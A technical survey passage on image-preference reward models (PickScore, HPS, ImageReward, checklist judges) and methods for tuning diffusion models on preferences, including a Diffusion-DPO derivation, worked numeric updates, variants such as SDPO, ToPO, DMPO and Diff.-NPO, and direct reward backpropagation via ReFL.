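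Scorers tend to do best on data like their training data. PickScore beats HPS v2 by almost seven points on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it on HPD v2. HPSv3's 76.9% was also measured on data like its training data, using pairs that Ma and colleagues had filtered for strong agreement among raters. Results for the same scorer on the same data can also differ between papers. Ma and colleagues report 74.0% accuracy for ImageReward on HPD v2, while Zhang and colleagues report 70.6%. A lead of two or three points in a paper that introduces a new scorer is therefore weak evidence that the new scorer is better.

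Human disagreement limits all these figures. No scorer exceeds 67.5% on ImageReward's pairs, but Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore's 70.5% "superhuman" because human experts scored 68.0%. However, the experts were friends and colleagues who did not know what the user had wanted, and a 2.5-point gap on a test of 500 pairs could easily be due to chance.

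*RubricRM* (2026) tests on MMRB2, a set of 1,000 text-to-image pairs, and on the older GenAI-Bench. It reports mismatched images and wrong preference labels in GenAI-Bench and filters them out, so its results on that benchmark are not comparable with earlier ones.

### What each signal rewards and what it misses

CLIP similarity gives a picture a higher score when it contains what the prompt mentions. Zhang and colleagues found that it was 82.7% correct in choosing which picture matched the prompt better, but only 61.7% correct in choosing which had better detail. The aesthetic predictor, trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated images, was 82.9% correct on aesthetics. However, it does not use the prompt, so tuning a generator on it alone does not reward drawing what the user asked for.

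PickScore, HPS and ImageReward combine visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt in one score, so an attractive image can score well despite missing a detail. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a more attractive image than CLIP did, sometimes even when that image was less faithful to the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator can raise such scores through brightness, contrast and saturation. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select images over several rounds of refinement, the results were oversaturated. In *Guidance Matters*, the HPS v2 score rose with the guidance scale even as the images degraded.

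These scorers are also poor at checking a picture against a detailed prompt. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the scorer the same picture with a correct and an incorrect description, so that how good the picture looks could not affect the comparison. The scorer should score the correct description higher, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

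| Scorer | Human choices (ImageReward pairs) | Arrangement of objects (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 57.1% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

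The four older scorers performed close to chance on all three skills, though they usually detected an object that the description had added or replaced. *DPOK* (2023) reported much better results for ImageReward, with 79.7% on prompts about location and 73.7% on prompts about count. That test compared different pictures for one prompt, so a picture with the wrong count may also have looked worse in other ways that ImageReward could detect.

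The last row is the simplest vision-language judge. Su and colleagues asked the model whether this was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. It was far better than the reward models at recognizing what was in the picture, but barely better than chance at predicting which picture people preferred. They conclude that preference training weakens the vision-language model's understanding. Their comparison with HPSv3 is imperfect because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as its starting point, whereas its developers name the earlier Qwen2-VL. However, they saw the same loss when they trained a smaller Qwen model on preferences. To counter it, they mix ordinary preference pairs with pairs that share a picture but have different prompts. Pictures selected with the resulting scorer did better on GenEval than those selected with HPSv3.

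A vision-language judge can also score images against a checklist. Ban and colleagues had a language model break 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions, then scored each image by the share of its questions that a judge answered yes. A further 26,000 questions covered things that should be absent. These could penalize acceptable additions, since a prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style doesn't rule out a woman or some flowers. A classifier therefore decided which prompts called for strict adherence, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 89.5% of 400 prompts. Checklists make low scores easy to explain, but the judge's mistakes directly affect the reward. *DyCoRM* (2026) similarly argues for choosing criteria to suit each prompt instead of using a fixed list.

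Rule-based checks are narrower still. GenEval runs an object detector and checks whether the objects it finds, and their number, colour and position, match the prompt. Other checks run text-recognition software on the picture and compare the result with the requested words. Because these checks measure facts about the picture, the right test is how often the detector or text reader is wrong, and on what kinds of picture, rather than accuracy on human choices. They also ignore anything outside the rule, so a picture of five badly drawn dogs passes a test for five dogs.

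A final bias, against rich detail, may grow as generators improve. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP penalise detail because a short prompt describes only a little of what a detailed picture shows, so the similarity between the two falls as detail increases. To test this, they had a language model expand the prompts and generated new pictures from the expanded versions. CLIP similarity ranked the new picture above the one that users had originally preferred in 52.8% of cases, ImageReward in 58.0% and PickScore in 75.4%. Ba and colleagues assumed the new picture was always better and did not have people compare the two, so the figures show a tendency in the scorers but not how far people would disagree with it.

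### PickScore and visible artefacts

Extra fingers and melted objects are among the most common complaints about generated pictures. Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of the generated images in Pick-a-Pic were free of such faults. They then measured the correlation between PickScore, as released, and their annotators' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Scorer | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Prompt match | Overall |
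|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the ratings | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Liang and colleagues' scorer | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

PickScore was essentially unrelated to plausibility. A network could learn to detect the faults, since even ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 0.50 after training on the ratings.

The 0.01 may be somewhat too harsh, because it comes from pictures for many different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training does not put those on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues compared pictures for the same prompt. Their detail label covers distorted faces, hands and limbs, and PickScore agreed with it in 56.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Both studies indicate that selecting or tuning with PickScore does almost nothing to make a generator draw hands correctly, and that a rise in PickScore is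 no evidence that artefacts have become rarer. Reducing artefacts requires a reward trained on plausibility ratings, and people to check the outcome. With marked regions, a developer can also have the generator redraw only the part of the picture that the heat map flags.

### Whether detailed feedback is worth the cost

Detailed ratings take longer to collect than choices. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detailed ratings lead to a better reward model. The study used about 5,000 pictures, each rated by nine people for how satisfied they were with it. One reward model learned this rating directly. The others predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the picture was distorted or its objects matched the prompt, and then combined them into a final score.

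The direct model predicted held-out ratings better, and its lead was larger at equal cost, assuming each attribute costs as much to collect as an overall rating. The detailed labels did help in a second, artificial experiment where the researchers knew exactly which attributes determined the preference.

Noise in the attribute labels could explain part of the negative result, since the labels came from PaLI, a vision-language model, and related automatic tools. Zhang and colleagues used human ratings for each quality and got more favourable results. They compared one model trained on all four ratings with models of the same design trained on one rating each. Joint training raised accuracy on overall preference only from 73.5% to 74.2%, but it raised accuracy on detail from 76.8% to 85.2%.

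The studies suggest that simple choices between pictures are enough to predict which one people will like overall. Detailed ratings help when a developer wants to correct a particular fault, but only if people supply them.

### Whose preferences, and whether they fit on one scale

Neither Pick-a-Pic's users nor HPD v2's raters represent the general public. Pick-a-Pic's users came from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and joined because they wanted to make pictures. HPD v2's raters were 57 contractors, 50 of them aged 35 or under. Wu and colleagues describe the raters as average annotators without training in art.

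Quality control narrows the range of taste in the data. For HPDv3, a rater had to match the answers of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. For MHP, Zhang and colleagues removed workers whose answers often differed from the majority's. Such rules remove careless raters but also careful ones with unusual taste, and they make the remaining choices easier to predict. Pick-a-Pic keeps an anonymous identifier for each user, so it can be used to model individual taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 users with the most pairs.

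Pooling raters' choices can produce group preferences that no set of scores can represent, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank pictures A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three pictures the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair, although the raters split 67 to 33.

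Hu, Bai and colleagues (*Towards General Preference Alignment*, 2026) raise this objection against most current tuning methods. They replace the score with the probability that one picture beats another, and train the generator so that its pictures win as often as possible against those of its previous version. They report better results than earlier preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. These results do not establish that allowing for circular preferences caused the improvement, because the method also trains on fresh pictures and its final loss has the same logistic form as Bradley-Terry.

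The common datasets are poorly suited to measuring how often raters have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A rater who ranks four images cannot produce a circle, so the training rankings in HPD v2 don't capture any that the same rater might have shown in separate choices. If a reward model that gives each image a single score labels the new pairs, its labels cannot be circular either.

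## Tune a diffusion model directly on preference pairs

DPO tunes a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023, and Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models the same year as Diffusion-DPO. Most later methods for image pairs change one part of its loss, so the derivation below shows where each part comes from. It follows *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026), with some steps from *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*.

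### From the reward objective to a loss on pairs

The starting point is the goal described earlier, a high reward $r(c,x)$ with a KL penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for leaving the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Written out, the optimal model for this goal is

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

where $Z(c)$ rescales the probabilities for prompt $c$ so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

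$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

A picture's reward therefore depends on how much more probable it is under the optimal model than under the reference model, plus a constant that is the same for every picture with that prompt.

DPO uses this equation in reverse. It treats the model in training, $p_\theta$, as if it were already optimal for some unknown reward, and adjusts the model until that implied reward explains the choices people made. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the constant, which leaves

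$$P(x_w \succ x_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the reference model produces the winner and the loser equally often, and the tuned model produces the winner twice as often as the loser. The implied odds that a person prefers the winner are then 2 to 1 with $\beta = 1$, and $2^{10}$ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1, with $\beta = 10$. A large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model near the reference because a small change in the model is enough to account for a strong preference.

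### Replacing the probability of a picture

A language model can calculate a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but a diffusion model cannot easily calculate an image's probability, $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, because this requires summing over every denoising path that could have produced the image. Diffusion-DPO avoids this sum with one change to the objective, one bound and one approximation.

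The change is to apply the KL penalty to whole paths, from pure static $x_T$ to finished picture $x_0$, instead of to finished pictures. The penalty on paths is always at least as large as the penalty on pictures, so keeping it small keeps both small. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

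The starting static has the same probability under both models, so it drops out.

The sum equals $T$ times the average over noise levels, and this average is inside the function $-\log\sigma$. That function is convex, so its value at an average is never greater than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, which we can minimise in training using one randomly chosen noise level per pair.

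Diffusion-DPO approximates the noisy images along the path by adding random noise to the finished picture, as in ordinary training. An exact method would use those the model itself would have passed through to generate that picture. The two kinds of path are not guaranteed to match.

Each remaining term compares two Gaussian steps with the same spread, so only their means differ, and the means depend on the networks' noise estimates. Write $e_\theta = \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ for the squared error of the tuned model's estimate and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's. Averaged over the possible next images, the logarithm for one step becomes

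$$-\omega_t\,(e_\theta - e_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

with $\alpha_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ as in the sampling formula for diffusion models. The final loss, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser, is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,T\,\omega_t\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

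Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over preference pairs, noise levels and noise samples. Implementations usually replace $\beta T\omega_t$ with a single constant, also called $\beta$, which is why published values of $\beta$ run into the thousands. For a flow-matching model, the same formula uses the error in the predicted direction instead of the error in the predicted noise.

Four squared errors, two from each model, replace the intractable probability. Computing them takes four network passes per preference pair, without sampling any images.

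### One update in numbers

Take $\beta = 2000$ and suppose the networks make these invented errors on one pair, averaged over all the values in the noisy image:

| Picture | Reference model's error | Tuned model's error | Difference | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.1002 | 0.1000 | −0.0002 | Lower the error |
| Loser | 0.1300 | 0.1301 | +0.0001 | Raise the error |

The bracket in the loss is −0.0002 − 0.0001 = −0.0003, and multiplying by −2000 gives 0.6. The tuned model therefore implies a 65% chance that a person prefers the winner, and the loss is 0.44. Its gradient is

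$$\nabla L = 2000 \times (1-0.65)\times\big(\nabla e^w_\theta - \nabla e^l_\theta\big)$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it lowers the noise-prediction error on the winner, as ordinary diffusion training does, and raises it on the loser. The sampler therefore becomes more likely to produce images like the winner and less likely to produce images like the loser.

The reference errors are constants, so they have no gradient. They affect only the pair's weight in the update, here 0.35. If the update changes the tuned errors to 0.0999 and 0.1302, the implied probability rises to 73% and the weight falls to 0.27. Before training, the tuned and reference models are identical, so every difference between their errors is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

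### When the predictions for both pictures get worse

The loss depends only on the gap between the two differences. If the update had instead raised the winner's error to 0.1007 and the loser's to 0.1310, the bracket would still be −0.0005 and the implied probability still 73%. The loss would fall by the same amount, even though the tuned model would predict the noise worse than the reference model on both pictures.

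In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between the errors on winners and losers widened as intended in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but both errors rose. With long training, the pictures became oversaturated and developed faulty textures. The model uses the same weights for both winners and losers, so a change that worsens its prediction for one can worsen it for the other.

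Their remedy is to scale down the loser's part of the gradient. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors and $\lambda$ the weight on the loser, with $\lambda = 1$ for plain DPO. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the winner's error by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

The winner's error does not rise as long as $\lambda \le \|g_w\|^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$. If the dot product is zero or negative, any $\lambda$ is safe. For example, if a model has two weights, with $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, the dot product is 2 and $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1. Plain DPO then raises the winner's error by $\eta$, while any $\lambda$ below 0.5 lowers it.

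Computing this limit exactly requires gradients for every weight in the network, which raised the time per update from 183 to 314 seconds in one test. Fu and colleagues instead use the gradients at the network's output, which the loss needs anyway, and multiply the limit by $1-\mu$ to allow for the resulting error. They also cap $\lambda$ at 1. The update then took 184 seconds and gave nearly the same scores.

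On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised Diffusion-DPO's PickScore from 0.2131 to 0.2174. A fixed $\lambda$ reached 0.2158, so giving the losing image less weight accounted for well over half the gain. The best setting for this model was $\mu = 0.9$, which cuts the losing image's influence to a tenth of the computed limit whenever the two gradients conflict. This setting is close to training on winning images alone. On Stable Diffusion XL, the PickScore rose less, from 0.2288 to 0.2308.

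The protection also holds only for small steps, since the formula ignores the curvature of the loss.

### A reference model that goes stale

As in the worked update, a preference pair has less effect on training once the tuned model has moved away from the reference in the right direction. Kang and colleagues argue that this keeps Diffusion-DPO too close to the reference, and they observed only subtle changes in its images.

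The obvious ways to move the model further from the reference did not work on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$ made the model collapse, and its PickScore fell from 21.36 to 19.75 (some studies multiply PickScore by 100). Lowering $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference, reduced the score slightly, to 21.26.

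Kang and colleagues instead replace the reference with a copy of the current model every 16, 32 or 64 updates. Immediately after each copy, the differences are all zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5 again, so the model has to build up new differences from its current state. Without a limit, repeatedly replacing the reference made the prediction errors grow until image quality broke down. They therefore use a few winners from each batch to estimate how far the reference has drifted from the original model, and stop updating the reference once the drift passes a threshold.

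The moving reference raised the PickScore from 21.36 to 21.88. A second change was to train more often at high noise levels, where a picture's layout forms and where the tuned model's implied preferences agreed less often with people's. This change alone lowered the score to 21.10, and adding it to the moving reference raised the score from 21.88 to 21.93, so nearly all the gain came from the moving reference.

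PickScore may overstate these results because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which also supplied the training pairs. On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the new model beat Diffusion-DPO in 75% of comparisons scored by PickScore but only 54% of those scored by CLIP. Both win rates come from automatic scorers, not human raters.

### Pairs that come from other models

Stored preference pairs record what people thought of images from particular generators. A newer generator may never make the mistakes in the rejected images, so it gains little from learning to avoid them, and the data may not include its own typical mistakes.

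Diff.-NPO, which Hu and colleagues developed in response to circular preferences, makes its preference pairs during training. For each prompt, the current model generates eight pictures in ten denoising steps each. Five automatic scorers (PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward) rank the pictures, and those with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and the loser.

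The loss also compares the model with two references, the original model and the model as it was after the previous update. With $\Delta = e^w - e^l$ for each model, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is

$$-\beta\big[\Delta_\theta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - (1-\gamma)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{prev}}\big]$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary DPO on fresh pairs. At $\gamma = 0$ the model is trained only to improve on its last version, with no constraint keeping it close to the original. An even mix of the two worked best on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an average ImageReward score of 0.89, compared with 0.69 at $\gamma = 1$.

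Hu and colleagues also compared fresh pairs with stored ones. The table gives win rates against the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, as judged by each automatic scorer:

| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 73.3% | 69.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| DPO on fresh pairs | 77.4% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 73.4% |
| Diff.-NPO | 81.6% | 84.6% | 60.3% | 85.1% | 80.8% |

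The comparison favours the fresh pairs because the five scorers used to evaluate the results also chose the winners and losers in those pairs, whereas people chose them in the stored pairs. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from learning to produce what these scorers rate highly, and how much cannot be determined from the table. A fair test would use human judges, or at least a scorer not used for labelling.

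The fresh pictures were often poor because of the short sampling. Training on the winners alone made Stable Diffusion XL worse than the untuned model on average, while DPO on the same pairs improved its scores. The rejected pictures clearly helped here, since a model can learn which of two poor pictures is better without copying either.

### One label for a whole picture

A person may prefer one picture of a robot because the "42" on its chest is legible. Diffusion-DPO applies that single judgement evenly to every part of the picture and every noise level, including the background, which played no part in the choice.

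Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, estimate where the judgement belongs from the reference model's errors. They add the same noise to both pictures at four noise levels and measure the reference model's squared error at each location $s$. The size of the gap,

$$D(s) = \big|\,e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}(s) - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,\big|$$

up to a weight for the noise level, shows where the model responds differently to the two pictures. Averaging the gaps over noise levels gives a map of places, and averaging them over places gives a weight for each noise level. If the errors at one spot are 0.1 and 0.4, the gap is 0.3 whichever picture won. The map therefore determines only how strongly each place counts, while the human label still determines the direction of the update.

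Suppose a picture has four regions, and the gap is 0.3 on the robot's chest and 0.1 on each of the other three. The chest has 0.5 of the total gap, and each other region has 0.17. ToPO averages these shares with an even split of 0.25 per region, which gives 0.375 for the chest and 0.21 for each of the others. The chest then counts 1.8 times as much as any other region.

Two pictures made separately for one prompt differ almost everywhere, so the map also highlights differences that have nothing to do with the prompt. To reduce their weight, ToPO uses the reference model's cross-attention, the layers that link words to regions of the picture. It scores each prompt word by how much of the error gap falls on the regions linked to that word in the winning picture. It then projects these scores back onto the picture, giving more weight to regions tied to words on which the two pictures differ.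 The resulting map $W(s)$ multiplies the errors at each location, and the noise-level weight multiplies $\beta$.

A smaller extra term uses the pixel-by-pixel average of the two pictures. It penalises the model when its prediction for this average is closer to its prediction for the loser than to its prediction for the winner.

In 300 controlled cases, colour, shape and texture words received 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words in the same prompt. Words for number and position received no extra weight, so the word scores are unlikely to focus training on correcting miscounted or misplaced objects.

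Xu and colleagues trained ToPO and Diffusion-DPO three times each with the same starting models, data order and number of updates. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO scored higher on all five automatic measures, including PickScore (21.55 against 20.93). On Stable Diffusion XL, ToPO scored higher on HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIP but slightly lower on PickScore and aesthetics. Even so, 16 people in a blind study of the Stable Diffusion XL models preferred ToPO's images in 63.3% of comparisons.

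It is less clear how much the placement of the weights matters. In single runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full method reached a PickScore of 21.54, compared with 21.24 for even weights. Randomly shuffled weights, which have no connection to the picture, reached 21.38, about halfway between the two. The method also requires a model that predicts noise and has cross-attention layers, so it would need further work to apply to flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.

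### Changing the labels, the reference or the divergence

Diffusion-KTO (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) trains on single images that people marked as good or bad, so it suits products that collect only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of preference pairs. It makes the good images more likely and the bad ones less likely, relative to the reference model. In published comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it usually scored slightly higher than Diffusion-DPO.

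MaPO still compares the winner with the loser, but it replaces the reference model with a fixed weight on the winner as an anchor. In Fu and colleagues' test, this reduced the time per update from 183 to 162 seconds and peak memory from 57.0 to 53.8 gigabytes. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their implementation of MaPO scored slightly below Diffusion-DPO on PickScore (0.2124 against 0.2131) but above it on HPS v2. The savings are modest, so MaPO makes most sense when a second copy of the model does not fit in memory.

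DMPO, the method proposed in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, keeps the pairs and the reference but changes how the loss measures the distance between the model and its target. Its developers argue that DPO minimises a forward KL divergence, which punishes the model for missing anything the target favours and so spreads its output thinly. DMPO minimises the reverse divergence, which punishes the model for producing things the target does not favour. Write $u$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss and $P = \sigma(u)$ for the implied probability that a person prefers the winner. The new loss is then

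$$f = P\log\frac{P}{1-\alpha} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant, unrelated to the noise schedule. The loss is lowest at $u = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 4.6 for $\alpha = 0.01$. DPO always rewards a wider gap, whereas DMPO aims for this one.

The two losses also differ in slope, which has size $1-\sigma(u)$ for DPO and $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,|u-4.6|$ for DMPO. For a pair that the model ranks firmly the wrong way, with $u = -5$, these are 0.99 and 0.06. DPO therefore updates the model most strongly on such pairs, while DMPO barely updates it. DMPO's weak updates could help if the labels are wrong but hurt if the model is wrong.

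The DMPO paper reports a PickScore of 0.2195 on the HPS v2 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 0.2133 for Diffusion-DPO. Fu and colleagues had no official code, so they wrote their own implementation and got 0.2131 for both methods. They also saw the winner's error drift upwards under DMPO, as it did under DPO. It is therefore still unclear whether the reverse divergence offers an advantage.

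### How Stable Diffusion 3 used DPO

Stable Diffusion 3 is an early example of DPO on large commercial models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) describes how its developers left the original weights alone and trained small added matrices of rank 128, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The rank limits how complex a change these matrices can make. Training ran for 4,000 iterations on the 2-billion-parameter model and 2,000 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

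The comparison between the tuned and base models used 128 prompts, with about three voters for each. That is roughly 384 votes per comparison, enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. If people had no preference, chance alone could produce a split of 55% to 45%.

### Practical choices

DPO usually uses its starting model as the reference too, so that model's faults carry over. Xu and colleagues started Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a version already fine-tuned on the preferred images, and Stable Diffusion XL from the base model. This fits the earlier evidence that such fine-tuning helps the smaller model and can harm the larger one. Starting from a fine-tuned model does not guarantee a further gain, though. Their supervised version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a PickScore of 21.18, which fell to 20.93 after plain Diffusion-DPO. Scoring the starting model as well as the base model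 would reveal such a loss.

Published learning rates seem to differ a thousandfold. Kang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues quote $10^{-8}$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the DMPO and ToPO studies quote $10^{-5}$. Much of the difference may be notation, because Hu and colleagues multiply their rate by the batch size, and $10^{-8}\times 2{,}048$ is about $2\times10^{-5}$. Anyone copying a rate should check whether the code does this too, since a fivefold increase wrecked Kang and colleagues' model. Fu and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for Stable Diffusion XL.

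The right value of $\beta$ depends on whether the code sums or averages the errors and whether it includes a factor of one half, so the same value may have a different effect in another implementation. DMPO uses 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6,000 for Stable Diffusion XL and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Within one implementation, the exact value seems to matter less. ToPO's PickScore stayed between 21.40 and 21.54 as $\beta$ went from 500 to 4,000.

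**The number of updates.** Pick-a-Pic V2 has 851,293 pairs after removing ties, which make up about 12% of the total. ToPO trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 500 updates of 1,024 pairs each, which covers about 60% of the set, and most scores were near their best after about 300 updates. Fu and colleagues ran 2,000 updates of 2,048 pairs each, nearly five passes through the data. When they trained plain Diffusion-DPO for longer, its scores rose early and then levelled off or fell. It makes sense to save the model every hundred updates or so and choose among the saved versions using prompts that are not in the final test.

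**Stored or fresh pairs.** Training on stored pairs takes much less compute. For each fresh pair, Diff.-NPO has to generate eight images at ten steps each, which takes at least 80 passes through the network, and then run five scorers. People can also label stored pairs directly, which keeps a scorer's blind spots, such as PickScore's failure to penalise distorted hands, out of the training signal. Fresh pairs are most useful when the model makes better images than the generators that produced the stored pairs, and when people can label them. If automatic scorers supply the labels, training is close to maximising their scores directly and carries the same risk of exploiting their errors.

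Old pairs can still improve newer models. The DMPO study, which trained on Pick-a-Pic V2, reports that DPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's PickScore from 0.2223 to 0.2281. Fu and colleagues tuned Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, on about 33,000 generation and editing pairs. Plain DPO raised its HPS v2 score only from 0.2986 to 0.2997, while the version with the safeguard for the winner reached 0.3082.

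## Tune a diffusion model by differentiating the reward

When an automatic scorer labels a pair for DPO, training uses only which picture scored higher. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are neural networks, so backpropagation can also compute how a small change to any pixel would change the score. This gradient gives a direction for each of the 786,432 values in a 512-by-512 colour picture. Direct reward fine-tuning backpropagates it through the decoder and some of the denoising steps to update the generator's weights.

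### The update rule

The training loop generates a picture $x_0$ from static $x_T$, scores it, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the score:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, r\big(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),\,c\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The rule works because each denoising step is ordinary arithmetic on the network's output, so the final image is a differentiable function of the weights.

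Take a flow-matching sampler with steps numbered from $N$, at the static, down to 1. Each step computes $x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i v_\theta(x_i)$, where $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction and $h_i$ the step length. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the score with respect to $x_i$. The chain rule gives

$$g_i = \Big(I - h_i\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^{\!\top} g_{i-1}, \qquad \nabla_\theta r = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} g_{i-1}$$

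The backward pass starts with $g_0$, the gradient at the final image, and works back to the initial noise, adding one term to the weight update at each step.

This chain can make the gradient unstable. Over 50 steps, the gradient at the earliest step is about 107 times $g_0$ if every step enlarges it by 10%, and less than 1% of $g_0$ if every step shrinks it by 10%.

### Counting stored network evaluations

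Each term in the sum also needs the network's internal activations from that step, so the computer has to keep them until the backward pass. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, put the cost at about 20 gigabytes for one step of Stable Diffusion with one picture per batch. For a 50-step sampler, the counts are:

| Steps that carry a gradient | Evaluations stored at once | Approximate memory | Stored at once with checkpointing | Evaluations to recompute |
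|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 200 GB | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 GB | 1 | 50 |

With classifier-free guidance, every count doubles because each step runs the network twice. The decoder and reward model need memory too.

Checkpointing saves only the noisy image at the start of each step and recomputes the activations, one step at a time, during the backward pass. Prabhudesai and colleagues first halved the memory to about 500 gigabytes by training only LoRA matrices. Checkpointing then reduced it to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubled the computation per update. It doesn't fix unstable gradients, because they still pass through just as many steps.

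### How many steps to train through

ReFL, introduced by Xu and colleagues in the ImageReward paper, backpropagates the reward gradient through one late denoising step. They sampled Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 40 steps and used ImageReward to score the clean picture that the model predicted at each step. All the scores were low for the first 15 steps, and they separated good pictures from bad ones only after about step 30.

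ReFL therefore picks one of the last ten steps at random, runs the sampler up to it without storing activations, and has the network predict the clean image directly from there. It scores this prediction and backpropagates through that one network evaluation. Xu and colleagues found that always using the last step made training unstable. They also mixed in the ordinary diffusion loss on 625,000 web images to slow overfitting.

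On 466 prompts from real users, ReFL's images won 58.8% of human comparisons with the untuned model. A supervised method that trained on filtered images won 55.2%, and reward weighting won 39.5%. The raters were apparently the researchers.

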